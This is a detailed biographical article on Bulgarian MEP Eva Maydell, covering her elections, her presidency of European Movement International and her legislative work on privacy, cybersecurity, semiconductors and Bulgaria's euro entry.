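# Eva Maydell: Bulgarian Member of the European Parliament and her work on European technology policy

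## Education, early career and three elections

Eva Maydell (née Paunova, born in Sofia in 1986) is a Bulgarian politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2014. She represents the centre-right party GERB (Citizens for European Development of Bulgaria) and belongs to the EPP Group, the Parliament's group of centre-right parties. From 2017 to 2023 she also led European Movement International, a network of pro-European organisations. Her parliamentary work has moved towards technology, and she drafted the industry committee's opinion on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. She changed her surname in 2017, so older documents use the name Eva Paunova, including the Parliament's *European Elections 2014* (2014), the official list of that year's winners.

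In April 2026 the European Parliament's *Eva MAYDELL* page listed her as a member of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) and a substitute on the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs (ECON). It also listed her as vice-chair of the delegation for relations with the United States and a substitute on the delegation for Japan. The EPP Group's *Eva MAYDELL* profile also lists her as vice-coordinator in ITRE. The biographies published with such lists are less reliable. The EPP Group's biography still places her on the internal market committee, where the Parliament no longer lists her. The *Vita* on her own website gives her age as 31 but mentions an election she won at 33.

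Boyko Borissov chairs GERB, which was founded in December 2006. The party governed Bulgaria for most of the period from 2009 to 2021 and again in 2025–2026, and was in opposition when Maydell first stood for election. It now runs in European elections jointly with a much smaller party, the Union of Democratic Forces (SDS), so some counts of GERB seats include an SDS member.

### How an MEP gains influence

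The Parliament has 720 members (MEPs), elected for five years, but only a handful shape any given law. Who they are depends first on the political groups, in which MEPs sit by political family and not by country. The groups share out committee seats, speaking time and the drafting of laws roughly according to their size. This gives an advantage to members of the EPP Group, which describes itself as the largest and oldest group. National delegations also have influence within the EPP Group. According to its *Vademecum of the Members*, the chairman, Manfred Weber, and ten vice-chairs regularly meet the delegation heads to prepare major decisions, and the heads also sit on the bureau that decides strategy.

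Most of the detailed work on a law happens in committee. When the European Commission proposes a law, the Parliament sends it to the committee that covers the subject, known as the committee in charge. Each political group has a coordinator on the committee, an MEP who speaks for the group and organises its work. The coordinators decide which group will handle the proposal, and that group names a rapporteur, who drafts the committee's text, seeks a majority for it and takes it to a vote. The other groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them. The rapporteur later leads the Parliament's side in talks with the Council, which represents the national governments, and the shadow rapporteurs take part.

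Other committees with an interest in the proposal can send the committee in charge an opinion, which is a set of amendments. An opinion has its own rapporteur, who drafts and negotiates it in much the same way. The committee in charge may reject every amendment, so writing an opinion gives an MEP a public position and something to bargain with, but no control over the final text.

Posts such as vice-coordinator (the coordinator's deputy) matter because they bring an MEP close to the group's decisions about who gets this work. In *MEP Eva Maydell*, an interview after the 2024 election, the Bulgarian news agency BTA asked Maydell about Bulgaria's place in the EU. She said that one MEP cannot change things alone in a parliament of more than 700, and that the important thing is to build bridges and persuade colleagues. She added that Bulgarian MEPs get results only when a stable government at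 home has clear priorities.

### Education and first jobs

PDC's *(Eva) Maydell*, a profile by a Dutch parliamentary documentation centre, gives the fullest set of dates for her early years. She took the International Baccalaureate diploma between 2002 and 2005, then earned a bachelor's degree at John Cabot University, an American university in Rome, where she studied international affairs and business administration from September 2005 to June 2008. She was president of the student government in her final year, and in 2008 the university gave her a prize for outstanding service to its community.

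Maydell took a leadership course at the Harvard Kennedy School, not a degree. PDC wrongly lists it under "Doctorate" and dates it from January to December 2012. Her website calls it a postgraduate qualification in leadership, and the EPP Group calls her an alumna. She is unlikely to have lived in Massachusetts for the full year, because by PDC's dates she was also working for an MEP throughout 2012.

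In 2007, while still a student, Maydell worked briefly in the office of the British ambassador in Sofia and as a trainee at UniCredit Bulbank, a large Bulgarian bank. From May 2008 to July 2009 she was an assistant in Rome at the International Development Law Organisation, an intergovernmental body that helps countries reform their laws and courts.

### From parliamentary staff to candidate

In September 2009 she moved to the European Parliament as political adviser to Iliana Ivanova, a GERB MEP who later became a European commissioner. She stayed until December 2012, when Ivanova was leaving for the European Court of Auditors. In January 2013 she became a senior adviser in the Parliament and coordinator of GERB's delegation to the European People's Party (EPP), the alliance of national parties behind the EPP Group.

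That job ended in January 2014 according to PDC's profile, or at her election that May according to the EPP Group's. According to her website, she had more than five years of experience in the Parliament before she became a member, but counting from September 2009, even the later date gives less than five.

The second job probably mattered more for what followed. According to the EPP Group's profile, she helped manage GERB's relations with the EPP and supported the party's leaders in their contacts with politicians across Europe. An adviser to one MEP learns how amendments and committee votes work, but a delegation coordinator deals with the whole delegation and with the party leadership at home. Those contacts matter because in Bulgaria a party's list largely decides who gets into the European Parliament. No published account explains why GERB chose her as a candidate, but by early 2014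 the people drawing up the list had good reason to know her.

The timing was also convenient for her. For the 2014 election, GERB gave the first four places on its list to Tomislav Donchev, a former minister for EU funds, and three sitting MEPs. Another sitting MEP, Monika Panayotova, asked the party to leave her off the list, citing her doctoral work, the news agency Novinite reported. The fifth place went to Eva Paunova, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria’s 2014 European Parliament elections* (2014). That would be enough for a seat if GERB again won five, as it had in 2009.

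### How Bulgaria's preference vote works

Bulgaria elects its 17 MEPs in a single national constituency. Voters choose a party's list, and each party wins seats in proportion to its votes. A voter may also cast a preference vote by ticking one candidate on the chosen list.

In February 2014, Bulgarian legislators set a 5% threshold for preference votes, according to the National Assembly's *Lawmakers vote 5 % preference threshold for candidates of parties and coalitions* (2014). Candidates can move up their party's list only if their preference votes reach 5% of all votes cast for the party. Otherwise, the party's own order stands.

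A few days after the 2014 vote, Margarita Zlatareva, a member of the Central Election Commission, explained how seats are filled at a meeting recorded in the commission's *ПРОТОКОЛ № 55* (2014). On her reading of the law, the commission declares the winners in list order, adjusted for preferences, and when a member later gives up a seat, the next candidate on the list takes it. A high place on the list can therefore help even a candidate who just misses out.

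### The elections of 2014, 2019 and 2024

Maydell has won a seat three times. The table compares her preference votes with the number she would have needed to move up the list at a 5% threshold. GERB's totals for 2019 and 2024 include its SDS partners.

| | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for GERB's list | 680,838 (30.4%) | 607,194 (31.1%) | 474,059 (23.6%) |
| Seats | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Maydell's place on the list | 5th | 4th | 6th or higher |
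| Her preference votes | 2,796 | 7,432 | 10,241 |
| Her share of the list's votes | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Preference votes needed (5%) | about 34,000 | about 30,400 | about 23,700 |

She never came near the threshold, so she won all three seats through her place on the list. This was clearest in 2014, when GERB took six seats, as The Sofia Globe's *Central Election Commission* (2014) reported, and she had the fewest preference votes of the six people who filled them. Emil Radev, one place below her on the list, had 3,275. Asim Ademov and Andrey Novakov, who missed out that May but entered the Parliament later in the term, also had more than she did. If GERB's seats had gone to the six candidates with the most preference votes, she would have finished eighth at best, without a seat, though voters might have behaved differently under that rule.

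By 2019 Maydell was a sitting MEP and had moved up to fourth on GERB's list, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgarian PM Borissov’s GERB party names European Parliament election candidates* (2019). Lilyana Pavlova, a former minister, was seventh on the list, which won six seats. Nikolov, in *The full list of MEPs from Bulgaria, re-shuffled by the preferential vote*, put Pavlova's preliminary total at just over 26,000 preferences, about three and a half times Maydell's. Pavlova still fell short of the preference threshold, so the list order held. BTA's *Central Election Commission Names Newly Elected Bulgarian MEPs* (2019) includes Maydell, but not Pavlova, among the six GERB winners.

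Preference votes did change the order of candidates on other parties' lists that year. Nikolov reports that nearly 37% of voters used them, and that they moved the former Socialist leader Sergei Stanishev from fifth to second on his party's list. The actor Andrei Slabakov rose from fourth to second on the list of the nationalist VMRO with only about 9,000 preferences. The threshold depends on the party's total vote, so it is much lower for a small party. Maydell's 7,432 preferences would have just met the threshold on VMRO's list but were about a quarter of what she needed on GERB's.

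Maydell might have kept her seat in 2019 on personal votes alone. At least five GERB candidates received more preference votes than she did, so she would have ranked sixth at best, with six seats to fill. Her position was a good deal stronger than in 2014, when personal votes alone would not have won her a seat.

In the June 2024 election GERB lost votes and a seat. Rosen Zhelyazkov, who headed its list, did not take up his place, so the party needed a sixth candidate to fill its five seats. Maydell took one of the seats without reaching the threshold, so she must have been sixth or higher on the list. Bulgarian National Radio's *Podcast in English* gave the threshold for that election as 15% rather than 5%, but her 2.2% was well short of both.

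Her personal vote has grown while GERB's total shrank by 30%, but most of the proportional increase came between 2014 and 2019, after her first term as an MEP. Between 2019 and 2024 her total rose by just over a third, while Novakov's tripled and that of another long-serving colleague, Andrey Kovatchev, nearly quadrupled. Both men passed 5% of GERB's vote in 2024. Her standing with the party is harder to measure, but GERB has put her in a winning place on its list three times running, and all four of its own MEPs elected to serve from 2024 had sat in the previous Parliament. She told BTA that this continuity was an asset because the delegation already had the experience and contacts to defend Bulgaria's priorities.

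### The commissioner's post in 2024

On 5 April 2024, before that year's election, Politico included Maydell in a list of 24 MEPs to watch and tipped her as Bulgaria's next European commissioner, although she had not yet announced that she would run for the Parliament again. The move was plausible because Mariya Gabriel had gone from GERB's delegation to the Commission in 2017, and the commissioner in office that spring, Ivanova, was Maydell's former employer.

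Each national government proposes its country's European commissioner, and a seat in the Parliament gives no claim to the post. The Commission's president assigns the portfolios, and the Parliament holds hearings before it votes on the Commission as a whole. In August 2024 Bulgaria's caretaker government nominated Ekaterina Zaharieva, a former foreign minister from GERB, and Julian Popov, a former environment minister. Zaharieva got the job and took office in December 2024, with responsibility for start-ups, research and innovation, while Maydell remained an MEP.

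## President of European Movement International and other work outside Parliament

Maydell's most prominent post outside Parliament was president of European Movement International (EMI), a Brussels-based network, from November 2017 until 2023. She also co-founded an education association in Bulgaria, started a technology conference in Brussels and took seats at several think tanks and forums. These roles widened her contacts well beyond GERB and the EPP Group, though they gave her no say over legislation.

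### What EMI is

EMI grew out of the campaigns for a united Europe that followed the Second World War. Socialists, liberals and federalists each had their own movement, and in May 1948 they met at a congress in The Hague. The committee that organised the congress became the European Movement on 25 October 1948, according to *The European Movement*, a history by the Luxembourg research centre CVCE. The new organisation started with 26 national councils, 11 of which were committees of exiles from Central Europe and Spain.

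EBD, EMI's German member, published the interview *Nachgefragt bei… Eva Maydell MdEP* for the 75th anniversary in 2023. In it, Maydell credited the movement with a pivotal role in creating the Council of Europe, the European Convention on Human Rights and the College of Europe in Bruges. CVCE's history supports the claim about the college most directly, tracing it to a conference the movement held in Lausanne in December 1949. On human rights, it describes preparatory work at a congress in Brussels in February 1949, which worked out which rights a European charter might protect.

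By 2025 EMI had 70 members, all of them organisations. Most are either national councils, which represent the movement in their countries, or European associations such as party alliances, trade union federations and environmental groups. EMI's *Articles of Association* (2023) commit members to a united Europe "with a federal character".

### What its president can decide

The members meet at least once a year in a Federal Assembly, which approves the budget and elects the president for a three-year term, renewable once. Between assemblies, a Board of 21 people runs the association and approves its policy positions, which members first draft in committees. The secretary general manages the staff and daily work. Petros Fassoulas has held that job since July 2015, including throughout Maydell's presidency.

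The president has one vote on the Board and no casting vote, because a tied vote defeats a proposal. Under the articles, the president can invite guests to Board meetings and call a meeting of the Members Council, a smaller body that reviews the Board's work. Contracts and other binding documents need signatures from two of the president, the secretary general and the treasurer. The president can therefore speak for EMI and influence its tone, but cannot alone commit it to a policy or spend its money.

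European Movement International had little money to spend. The table draws on its *Profit and Loss Accounts* (2020) and *Draft Budget 2021* (2020).

| Income | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission grant | €400,000 (43%) | €400,000 (22%) | €400,000 (43%) |
| Membership fees | €130,750 (14%) | €131,800 (7%) | €126,150 (14%) |
| Projects and other income | €389,402 (42%) | €1,290,348 (71%) | €405,000 (43%) |
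| Total | €920,152 | €1,822,148 | €931,150 |

Income nearly doubled in 2019 because of projects tied to that year's European elections. The Commission's grant was the steady source of income and slightly exceeded total wages, which were about €359,000 in 2019. Companies gave less, with the 2021 draft listing €25,000 in general corporate funding and €85,000 from the Italian firm Alicros for a single project.

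European Movement International (EMI) lobbies the EU institutions, so relying on an operating grant from one of them, the European Commission, was both awkward and risky. The grant stopped from 2026, and EMI asked the public for donations, calling the loss a serious threat to its work.

### Election, re-election and successor

Maydell joined the Board of European Movement International (EMI) a few months after she entered the Parliament. In November 2014 EMI's Federal Assembly, meeting in Rome, made her one of six vice-presidents, and EMI listed her as a representative of the EPP. Her earlier job as coordinator of GERB's delegation there probably helped.

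On 24 November 2017 the Assembly elected her president. She succeeded Jo Leinen, a German social democratic MEP who had served two terms. Under European Movement International's *Procedure for Elections* (2020), a candidate needs nominations from three member organisations and more than half of the valid votes. If nobody gets a majority, the top two candidates go to a run-off. European Movement International (2017) announced the result without giving a vote count or mentioning a rival.

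She was the first woman and the first eastern European in the post, according to CCRE's *MEP Eva Maydell is the new face of the European Movement International* (2017). In her victory statement, she promised a new story for Europe that would be more about the continent's future than its national pasts. In Bulgarian National Radio's *Bulgarian MEP Eva Maydell elected president of European Movement International*, she named three aims: a real debate with citizens about Europe's future, more activity among younger people, and stronger national members who would be heard in their own capitals.

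One of her new vice-presidents was Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who later became one of the Parliament's two lead rapporteurs on the AI Act. The two had therefore worked together across party lines for several years before working on the law.

The Assembly re-elected her at an online meeting in November 2020. Her website dates the vote to 19 November, while European Movement International (2020) dated its announcement 20 November. She said the biggest challenge was keeping and promoting shared European values, rather than the pandemic or the economic crisis, and called this her main mission for the new term. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen congratulated her personally, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *Bulgaria's MEP Eva Maydell gets re-elected as leader of European Movement International*.

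EMI limits its presidents to two terms, so she could not stand again in 2023. The members chose Guy Verhofstadt, a liberal MEP and former prime minister of Belgium, as president for the next three years.

### The 2019 election campaign

EMI's largest project under Maydell was its campaign to get people to vote in the 2019 European elections. Part of the campaign began before she became president, when EMI launched an alliance called ALL for Democracy in June 2017. Three weeks after the new Board first met in January 2018, the alliance held its next event, 48 Hours for Democracy, a workshop in Brussels that brought together 100 people from 23 EU countries (European Movement International, 2018).

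A European democracy festival was among the main ideas to come out of the workshop. Mads Hvid, EMI's head of projects, told its Dutch member, Europese Beweging, that staff had been thinking about one for a while and that the workshop persuaded them to go ahead. They modelled it on Nordic political festivals and chose a similarly remote place, the Dutch island of Texel. Democracy Alive ran there from 11 to 13 April 2019, with support from the European Parliament. The main speakers were the Brexit negotiator Michel Barnier and the competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager.

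About 200 people came to the festival's opening, and most already supported the EU, according to EUobserver's *Pro-EU 'nerds' gather on Dutch island for election plan*. A French student volunteering for the Parliament's own voting campaign asked why they were doing this "on a hidden island", and a German student activist admitted that it was hard "to get outside the bubble". Vestager answered that Denmark's festival had also started small. The Dutch festival cost EMI about €379,000 and brought in about €314,000.

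A second project tried to reach people who were less convinced. With money from the Open Society Initiative for Europe, EMI hired the polling company YouGov to study attitudes to democracy and authoritarianism in 13 EU countries, then presented the findings at discussions in 11 places, including Warsaw, Rome and Tallinn. European Movement International's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) put the combined reach of its activities before the election at 3.8 million people. This figure does not measure how many of them voted because of EMI.

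Maydell's own role is harder to identify. Luisa de Paula, who reported on the Texel festival for a vocational training association, recalled her speaking there of a more joyful and colourful kind of politics. In Euronews' *Low turnout at the European elections* (2019), Maydell said one reason for voters' lack of interest was that national politicians often blame European ones for problems at home. She was also a candidate that May, but EMI's programme was cross-party, and in the four weeks before the vote EMI held separate events with the EPP, the Socialists, the liberals and the Greens.

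### The Conference on the Future of Europe

Maydell's second term coincided with the Conference on the Future of Europe, the EU's year-long public consultation on reform. Panels of randomly chosen citizens debated proposals, and a plenary of citizens, politicians and civil society groups then discussed them.

EMI's members wanted a bigger place in it than the institutions were planning to give them. On 28 January 2021 the heads of the Spanish and Italian councils, Francisco Aldecoa and Pier Virgilio Dastoli, wrote to Maydell. Their letter, Movimiento Europeo's *Urgent Declaration about the participation of the Organized Civil Society* (2021), complained that the drafts they had seen did not mention organised civil society. They also wanted young people to debate with the institutions as equals, not in separate forums, and asked EMI to publish a declaration urgently.

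European Movement International (EMI) published its *Statement on the Conference on the Future of Europe* on 4 March 2021, six days before the presidents of the EU institutions signed the conference's founding declaration. EMI called for a structured role for civil society and asked the institutions not to take decisions by consensus, fearing that this would block ambitious proposals.

EMI got some of this. When the plenary first met in June 2021, EMI had three seats and people from its member organisations had 17 more, but MEPs, national parliamentarians and citizens had 108 seats each. The plenary did adopt its 49 final proposals by consensus in spring 2022, but this was less of an obstacle than EMI had feared, since some of the proposals would require changes to the EU treaties. EMI backed these too, and in *After the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2023) it called for a European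 Convention, the formal assembly that prepares treaty changes. According to its review of 2025, EMI was still campaigning to have the recommendations carried out.

Maydell attended the conference as an MEP, while a vice-president, the head of a federalist member organisation and Fassoulas took EMI's three seats, according to European Movement International's *EM International at the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2021). EMI's proposals to the conference ranged from health to migration, where it wanted a policy based on hosting and integrating people who cross Europe's borders. The proposals are not a reliable guide to Maydell's own opinions, because they had to satisfy members from the EPP to the Greens.

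Her two roles overlapped because EMI lobbies the Parliament. Euronews (2019) called it a "pro-European lobby", and in 2025 it sent policy emails to 500 MEPs. Under its conflict-of-interest rule, Board members must step aside if they have a competing financial interest, but a seat in the Parliament does not count as one. Leinen, Maydell and Verhofstadt were all sitting MEPs when they became president. Benifei argued for this mix in 2017, describing EMI as a "big tent" in which politicians, interest groups and civil society could agree on a common agenda. The arrangement gives EMI access to the Parliament and the MEP a platform, and both are open about it.

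### Education Bulgaria 2030 and Regulation4Innovation

In 2015, during her first term as an MEP, Maydell co-founded Education Bulgaria 2030, a non-profit association of more than 40 organisations and individuals. It encourages young Bulgarians to develop their skills, encourages businesses to hire them, and seeks a more modern school curriculum. Its best-known goal concerns functional illiteracy, which is the inability to understand and use a text despite being able to read the words. Maydell told the newspaper *Trud* that by 2030 all young people should finish secondary school functionally literate.

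That is a very ambitious target for an association, because the state controls the curriculum and trains the teachers. Even if literacy improved, it would be hard to tell how much the association had contributed. The project fits her other work at the time. An older profile at Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, also lists her as an ambassador for the Commission's campaign on digital skills and as the EPP Group's rapporteur on the New Skills Agenda, an EU training policy.

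Regulation4Innovation is closer to her work as a legislator. Maydell started this yearly conference in Brussels, where technology experts and businesspeople discuss developments in their sector. Her website listed it among her projects by October 2020. At the conference, she learns early how companies expect new rules to affect them. The companies also get time with an MEP who helps write those rules, so the choice of speakers and sponsors matters more than it would at an ordinary trade event.

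### Think tanks and international forums

Maydell's other posts are mostly advisory. Friends of Europe, a Brussels think tank, named her a European Young Leader in 2017 and put her on its board of trustees in June 2020. She has also been a council member of the European Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank.

She has several links to the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. The forum's profile of her, written while she was working on the Chips Act, the EU's semiconductor law, lists her as a board member of its Digital Europe programme and a member of its Global Future Council of Europe. A 2026 profile from the European Innovation Council, an EU funding body for new technology, still lists the Digital Europe board but not the Global Future Council. It adds that she is one of the forum's Young Global Leaders and co-founded the Council on the Future with the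 Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting on defence and foreign policy.

These posts connect her with executives, investors and security officials, while EMI's network consisted mainly of parties, unions and campaign groups. Her membership of the Spinelli Group is a better indication than these posts of how far she thinks European integration should go. The group is a network of MEPs and others who want a federal Europe, and Verhofstadt was one of its founders. It listed her as a member by April 2024.

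Her language is usually more cautious than the group's. In the 2023 anniversary interview, she called deeper integration "the path to a better future for all" and wanted the EU to be bolder in its reforms, but she did not mention a federation or new treaties. She explained her support by saying that she was born in Bulgaria before the fall of communism and that EU membership had meant a freer future for her family and her country.

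## Committee work: from consumer and financial rules to data and semiconductors

Maydell worked mostly on consumer and financial law in her first term, and since 2019 she has concentrated on industry and technology. She was already working on digital laws in her first term, and the bigger change was in how much influence her committee had over them.

| Term | Committees | Delegations |
|---|---|---|
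| 2014–2019 | Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO); ECON | China; United States |
| 2019–2024 | ITRE; ECON; special committee on AI in the digital age (EPP coordinator from September 2020) | Japan (vice-chair); United States |
| Since 2024 | ITRE (EPP vice-coordinator); ECON (substitute) | United States (vice-chair); Japan (substitute) |

### Payments and online services

Many of her first-term files came from the digital single market strategy, the Commission's 2015 plan to remove national barriers to online trade. Bruegel's older profile lists her work on the portability regulation, which lets people use film and music subscriptions while travelling in the EU, and on the directive on digital content, which gives buyers a remedy when an app or download is faulty. She also worked on cloud computing and the digitisation of industry, and was the EPP Group's rapporteur on financial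 technology.

She was the Parliament's main rapporteur on a law on charges for cross-border payments, according to GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava. This was her most powerful role in those years. The 2019 regulation stopped banks outside the eurozone from charging more for a euro transfer to another EU country than for a domestic transfer in the national currency. Bulgaria still used the lev, so Bulgarian customers were among those who gained. She was not the main rapporteur on the Chips Act or the AI Act.

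### The e-Privacy Regulation

The Commission proposed the e-Privacy Regulation in January 2017 to replace a 2002 directive on the confidentiality of electronic communications. The civil liberties committee was in charge of the proposal, with the Estonian social democrat Marju Lauristin as rapporteur. Maydell was rapporteur only for IMCO's opinion.

She argued in the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection* (2017) that the new law should clarify the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, and fill gaps in it without adding burdens. She wanted to delete an article that would have made providers erase messages after delivery, because people expect to find their old messages and the GDPR already limits what companies may do with stored data. She also wanted companies to be able to reuse data they had already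 collected, for compatible purposes such as developing services, and she opposed forcing users to choose their privacy settings.

IMCO adopted the opinion on 28 September 2017, and digital rights groups immediately attacked it. La Quadrature du Net (2017), a French group, called Maydell a "pro-business rapporteur" and named 19 MEPs who had backed the text. Twelve came from the EPP Group, four from the conservative ECR group and three from the liberals, including Kaja Kallas, who is now the EU's foreign policy chief. The European network EDRi objected in *European Parliament Consumer Protection Committee chooses Google ahead of citizens* (2017) that the opinion protected messages only in transit, so Google could analyse emails stored on its servers to build profiles of users.

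The dispute was largely about whether the GDPR gave enough protection. Under the GDPR, a company can process personal data without consent if it has another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest. The e-Privacy proposal relied much more on consent, so leaving stored messages to the GDPR would have given companies more freedom than the Commission intended. Maydell was right that people want to keep their messages, but an exception for that purpose would have solved the problem without removing the whole article.

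The opinion was stricter in places. It called for a ban on profiling children and targeting them with behavioural advertising, and it extended the law to private groups on social media. EDRi objected that a ban limited to children implied that profiling adults was acceptable. It also complained that the committee had deleted a duty to tell users about security risks. Maydell had written that users should know about serious risks, so the deletion may have gone further than she wanted.

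None of this became law. The civil liberties committee adopted its own text, but the European Parliament's *Stronger privacy rules for online communications* explained at the time that talks could not begin until the Council had a negotiating mandate. The Council did not agree one until February 2021. The two institutions never reached a deal, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

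### What changed when she joined ITRE

Maydell was already interested in technology when she joined ITRE in 2019. The EPP Group's biography from her first term lists the digital single market, small businesses and education among her key interests. In 2017 she won the New Technologies prize at the MEP Awards.

Later profiles credit her with two MEP awards. Bruegel's first-term profile already mentions both, so she won them before she joined ITRE. *The Parliament Magazine*, a private publication, runs the awards, although the World Economic Forum attributes them to the European Parliament. They reflect her reputation in Brussels rather than an official judgement of her work.

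ITRE put her in a better position to influence technology law. The committee led work on both the NIS 2 cybersecurity directive and the Chips Act, so she could negotiate the text itself instead of advising another committee. Her work also shifted from what people buy and do online, which had been her main subject in IMCO, to the networks, data and factories behind online services.

Early in her second term, Maydell worked on the European data strategy, the Commission's 2020 plan for a single market in which companies, researchers and public bodies could share data across borders. The Parliament responded in March 2021 with a non-binding resolution. She was also the EPP's coordinator on the special committee on AI, which studied the technology's effects but could not amend legislation.

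She also stayed on ECON, where she was the EPP Group's rapporteur on the committee's work on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, according to GLOBSEC. The Digital Services Act sets duties for online platforms over illegal content and other risks, and the Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms can treat competitors and business users. IMCO, which she had just left, was the lead committee for both.

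### The NIS 2 directive

Maydell was the EPP Group's shadow rapporteur for NIS 2, an EU cybersecurity directive, from the committee stage to the final vote. The directive requires organisations in important sectors, such as energy and health, to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. It replaced a 2016 directive that covered fewer organisations.

The new directive covers more organisations, tightens supervision and makes penalties more uniform across the EU. Companies must consider the security of their suppliers, since attackers can use a weakly protected supplier to reach a larger target. Each government must designate at least one computer security incident response team, a group of specialists who handle attacks.

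ITRE voted on its position in October 2021. According to the EPP Group's *Always be fully prepared for a cyberattack* (2021), MEPs strengthened the requirements for the response teams so that they could monitor networks in real or near real time and reverse-engineer attacks. The group also drew attention to smaller companies, which often assume that hackers have no interest in them. It did not say which changes Maydell had proposed herself.

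Parliament and Council reached a deal on the cybersecurity directive on 12 May 2022. In the EPP Group's *EU seals deal on stronger cyber resilience* (2022), Maydell said that differences between national rules created weaknesses that criminals could exploit. The group also said that the directive would spare small and medium-sized businesses an administrative burden. These aims are in tension, because a small supplier can be the weak point in a large company's defences. Maydell had shown the same concern about costs on e-Privacy, but on cybersecurity she accepted that businesses needed more rules.

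Before the Parliament's final vote in November 2022, Maydell called the directive "not a silver bullet", according to the EPP Group's *A boost for the EU's cyber resilience* (2022). She also pointed to that autumn's attacks on the Nord Stream gas pipelines and said Europe should protect its internet cables as carefully as its borders and pipelines.

### The Chips Act and her three roles

The Commission proposed the Chips Act in February 2022, after a shortage of semiconductors had held up production in many industries. The law has three parts:

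- The Chips for Europe Initiative funds research, design tools and pilot lines, where companies can test new production methods before building a factory.
- Factories that are the first of their kind in the EU can get special status, which brings faster permits and makes it easier for governments to subsidise them.
- Governments and the Commission monitor the supply chain. In a crisis, the Commission can require some factories to give priority to certain orders, or buy chips on behalf of several countries.

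The European Innovation Council's 2026 profile calls Maydell a lead negotiator on the Act. She led negotiations for the EPP Group, while Dan Nica, a Romanian social democrat, was the Parliament's rapporteur. ITRE adopted his report on 24 January 2023 by 67 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions.

Maydell said the EPP Group had made the proposal more practical and flexible, so that more factories and countries could benefit, including small ones. She also said it now offered more than subsidies, because governments would work with industry and researchers (EPP Group, 2023). The statement does not identify particular amendments as hers, and because the vote was so one-sided, it is hard to separate her influence from what nearly everyone wanted.

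She also drafted ECON's opinion on the Act. Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's work, lists it in *3 Opinions of Eva MAYDELL* without naming the committee, but the Polish version, the European Parliament's *Opinia Komisji Gospodarczej i Monetarnej* (2022), confirms that it came from ECON. She was therefore drafting ECON's advice to ITRE while negotiating in ITRE for her group. Parltrack's other two entries are her opinions on the AI Act and on the Single Market emergency instrument, a law to keep goods, services and workers moving across borders in a crisis. The list omits her e-Privacy opinion, so she has written at least four.

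Her third role was rapporteur for the Parliament on the Chips Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, national governments and industry. The partnership carries out much of the Chips for Europe Initiative by funding research and shared facilities. Maydell's report asked for it to support quantum technologies and photonics, which uses light to carry or process information. The report also called for better energy and water efficiency, more women in science and engineering, and more money for start-ups and smaller firms, according to the European Parliament's *Joint Undertakings under Horizon Europe*.

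The main argument was about funding. The Commission planned to take part of it from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which would leave less for other research. MEPs accepted some reallocation but also wanted new money. In the European Parliament's *Semiconductors*, Maydell acknowledged that the EU lacked the "enormous financial firepower of the US" but said its budget had to match the seriousness of the challenge.

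The Parliament adopted her report on 15 February 2023 by 594 votes to 15, with 27 abstentions. Although she was rapporteur, the Council was free to ignore her amendments, because it adopts the rules for such partnerships and only has to consult the Parliament. On the Chips Act she held the lesser title of group negotiator, but that law could not pass without the Parliament's agreement.

### The 20% target and Chips Act 2.0

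The Chips Act aimed to raise Europe's share of the world semiconductor market to 20% by 2030. When ITRE voted in 2023, Europe had less than 10% of global production capacity. The EU still accounted for less than 10% of production in 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). Market share, capacity and output are different measures, but Europe is not close to 20% on any of them.

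The Act helped to mobilise more than €52 billion in public and private investment, according to *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a summary from the European industry association AENEAS. Chip factories take years to build, so some of that money has yet to affect production. But other regions are expanding too, and the EU would have to more than double its share in about four years, so it will almost certainly miss the target.

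European Parliament Research blames part of the problem on the law's focus on very large factories, with too little attention to advanced chip design, packaging, materials and demand from European industry. This weakens Maydell's 2023 claim that the Parliament's version offered much more than subsidies. In her report on the Joint Undertaking, she had called for more design capacity, but the partnership could not create customers for European chips.

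On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed Chips Act 2.0, which would repeal and replace the 2023 law. It would speed up permits, support strategic projects and use public procurement for critical infrastructure to make supply chains more resilient. The Chips for Europe Initiative would gain a component for photonic circuits, according to the European Parliament's *Chips Act 2.0*.

The Commission presented the Cloud and AI Development Act on the same day. It aims to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years and would set sovereignty requirements for cloud companies that serve sensitive sectors, according to Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act*. *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing* (Magenta, 2026) reports that the Socialists and Democrats chose the Italian MEP Nicola Zingaretti as their shadow rapporteur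 in July.

Chips Act 2.0 has gone to ITRE, but Maydell's post as vice-coordinator there does not by itself make her one of its negotiators.

### Bulgaria's entry into the eurozone

Maydell is only a substitute on ECON in her third term, but she still leads one of its reports. At the end of April 2025, the committee assigned the report on Bulgaria's readiness for the euro to the EPP Group, and Maydell became rapporteur, according to BTA's *Maydell MEP Named European Parliament Rapporteur on Bulgaria’s Eurozone Preparedness*.

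A country that wants to join the eurozone must have low inflation, sound public finances, a stable exchange rate and moderate long-term interest rates. The Commission and the European Central Bank assess whether a country meets these conditions in convergence reports. The Council then decides after consulting the Parliament, so Maydell's report on Bulgaria mattered politically but was not binding.

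Maydell's own party led the government she was assessing, so she was hardly neutral, though she was not responsible for the technical judgement. She met Prime Minister Rosen Zhelyazkov on 6 June 2025 to discuss the resilience of public finances and a campaign to inform people and businesses about the change, the broadcaster BNT reported. Maydell congratulated the government on "a historic achievement" a month before the Parliament was due to vote.

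President Rumen Radev had proposed a referendum on the euro that May, but the speaker of the National Assembly refused to put it to the deputies. In an interview with bTV television, published in Fakti's *Eva Maydel* (2025), Maydell accused Radev of abusing a democratic instrument for personal and party purposes. She objected that the proposal came two weeks before the convergence reports, at the last step before final preparations. She said it also served people who wanted to distance Bulgaria from the EU.

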